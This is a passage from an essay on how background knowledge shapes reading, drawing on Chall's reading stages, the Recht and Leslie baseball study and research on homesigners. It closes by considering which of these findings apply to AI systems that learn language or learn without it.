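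The stages describe what usually happens in school, and they overlap. A six-year-old can learn something new from a picture book, and a law student is still learning to read contracts. Chall and colleagues later studied 30 children from low-income families. Many kept up in the early years but started to fall behind at about age nine, first on less common and more abstract words. They could read the words on the page, but apparently had heard fewer of them and knew less about what they referred to.

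Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, tested how much such knowledge matters. They chose 64 seventh and eighth graders and divided them into four equal groups by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Each student read an account of half an inning, then acted it out with small figures on a model field, retold it, and picked out its most important sentences.

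Knowledge of baseball made a large difference, while general reading ability made very little. Poor readers who knew the game did better than good readers who didn't. A fan who reads that a batter hit into a double play knows that two players are out and that the runners have changed, but a good reader who doesn't know the rules can't work this out from the words alone.

The baseball experiment used one short text on a subject with an unusual amount of jargon. Even the poor readers could read, so the experiment doesn't show that knowledge can replace that ability. It does support the point Marcus and Davis make with their example of the lost wallet, that writers leave out much of what readers need. The experiment doesn't show whether the fans' knowledge came from language, because they could have acquired it by playing or watching baseball, or from a parent's explanations.

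### What carries over to machines

The need for background knowledge probably carries over best from people to AI, since writers leave out the same things whoever is reading. The timetable of human learning doesn't apply to a language model, because it learns words and facts together from the same pages.

People need writing partly because they can listen to only a limited amount of speech. At 150 words a minute, someone who listened for eight hours every day for 60 years would hear about 1.6 billion words. The language model in LeCun's comparison learned from 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), nearly 20,000 times as many. A machine could process recorded speech at a similar speed, if enough recordings existed, and remember what it learned without reciting it. It could therefore learn more without reading than oral societies did, although a great deal of science exists only in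 print.

The homesigners' difficulty with numbers mostly reflects the limits of human memory. A program can store an exact count of nine in a single memory location without having a word for the number. Neural networks don't automatically count well, but engineers can give them a counter.

The homesigners' difficulty with false beliefs is harder to assess, because they lacked language and had few people to communicate with, none of whom fully shared their signing system. Each also saw the world from only one place at a time. An AI without language could watch millions of people look for things where they had left them, not knowing the things had been moved, and might learn to predict such mistakes. But it would start without whatever human brains have evolved for understanding other people, and the homesigners failed the tests even though they presumably had this.

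If language is needed only to acquire an ability, that requirement matters less for machines than for people. Each child has to learn about false beliefs from scratch, but developers can train a network once and copy it. They could also have a language-trained system demonstrate the ability on video or in simulation, then train a second system on the demonstrations. The second system might predict where Sally will look for her marble without knowing any language, though it would have learned this from a system that needed language.
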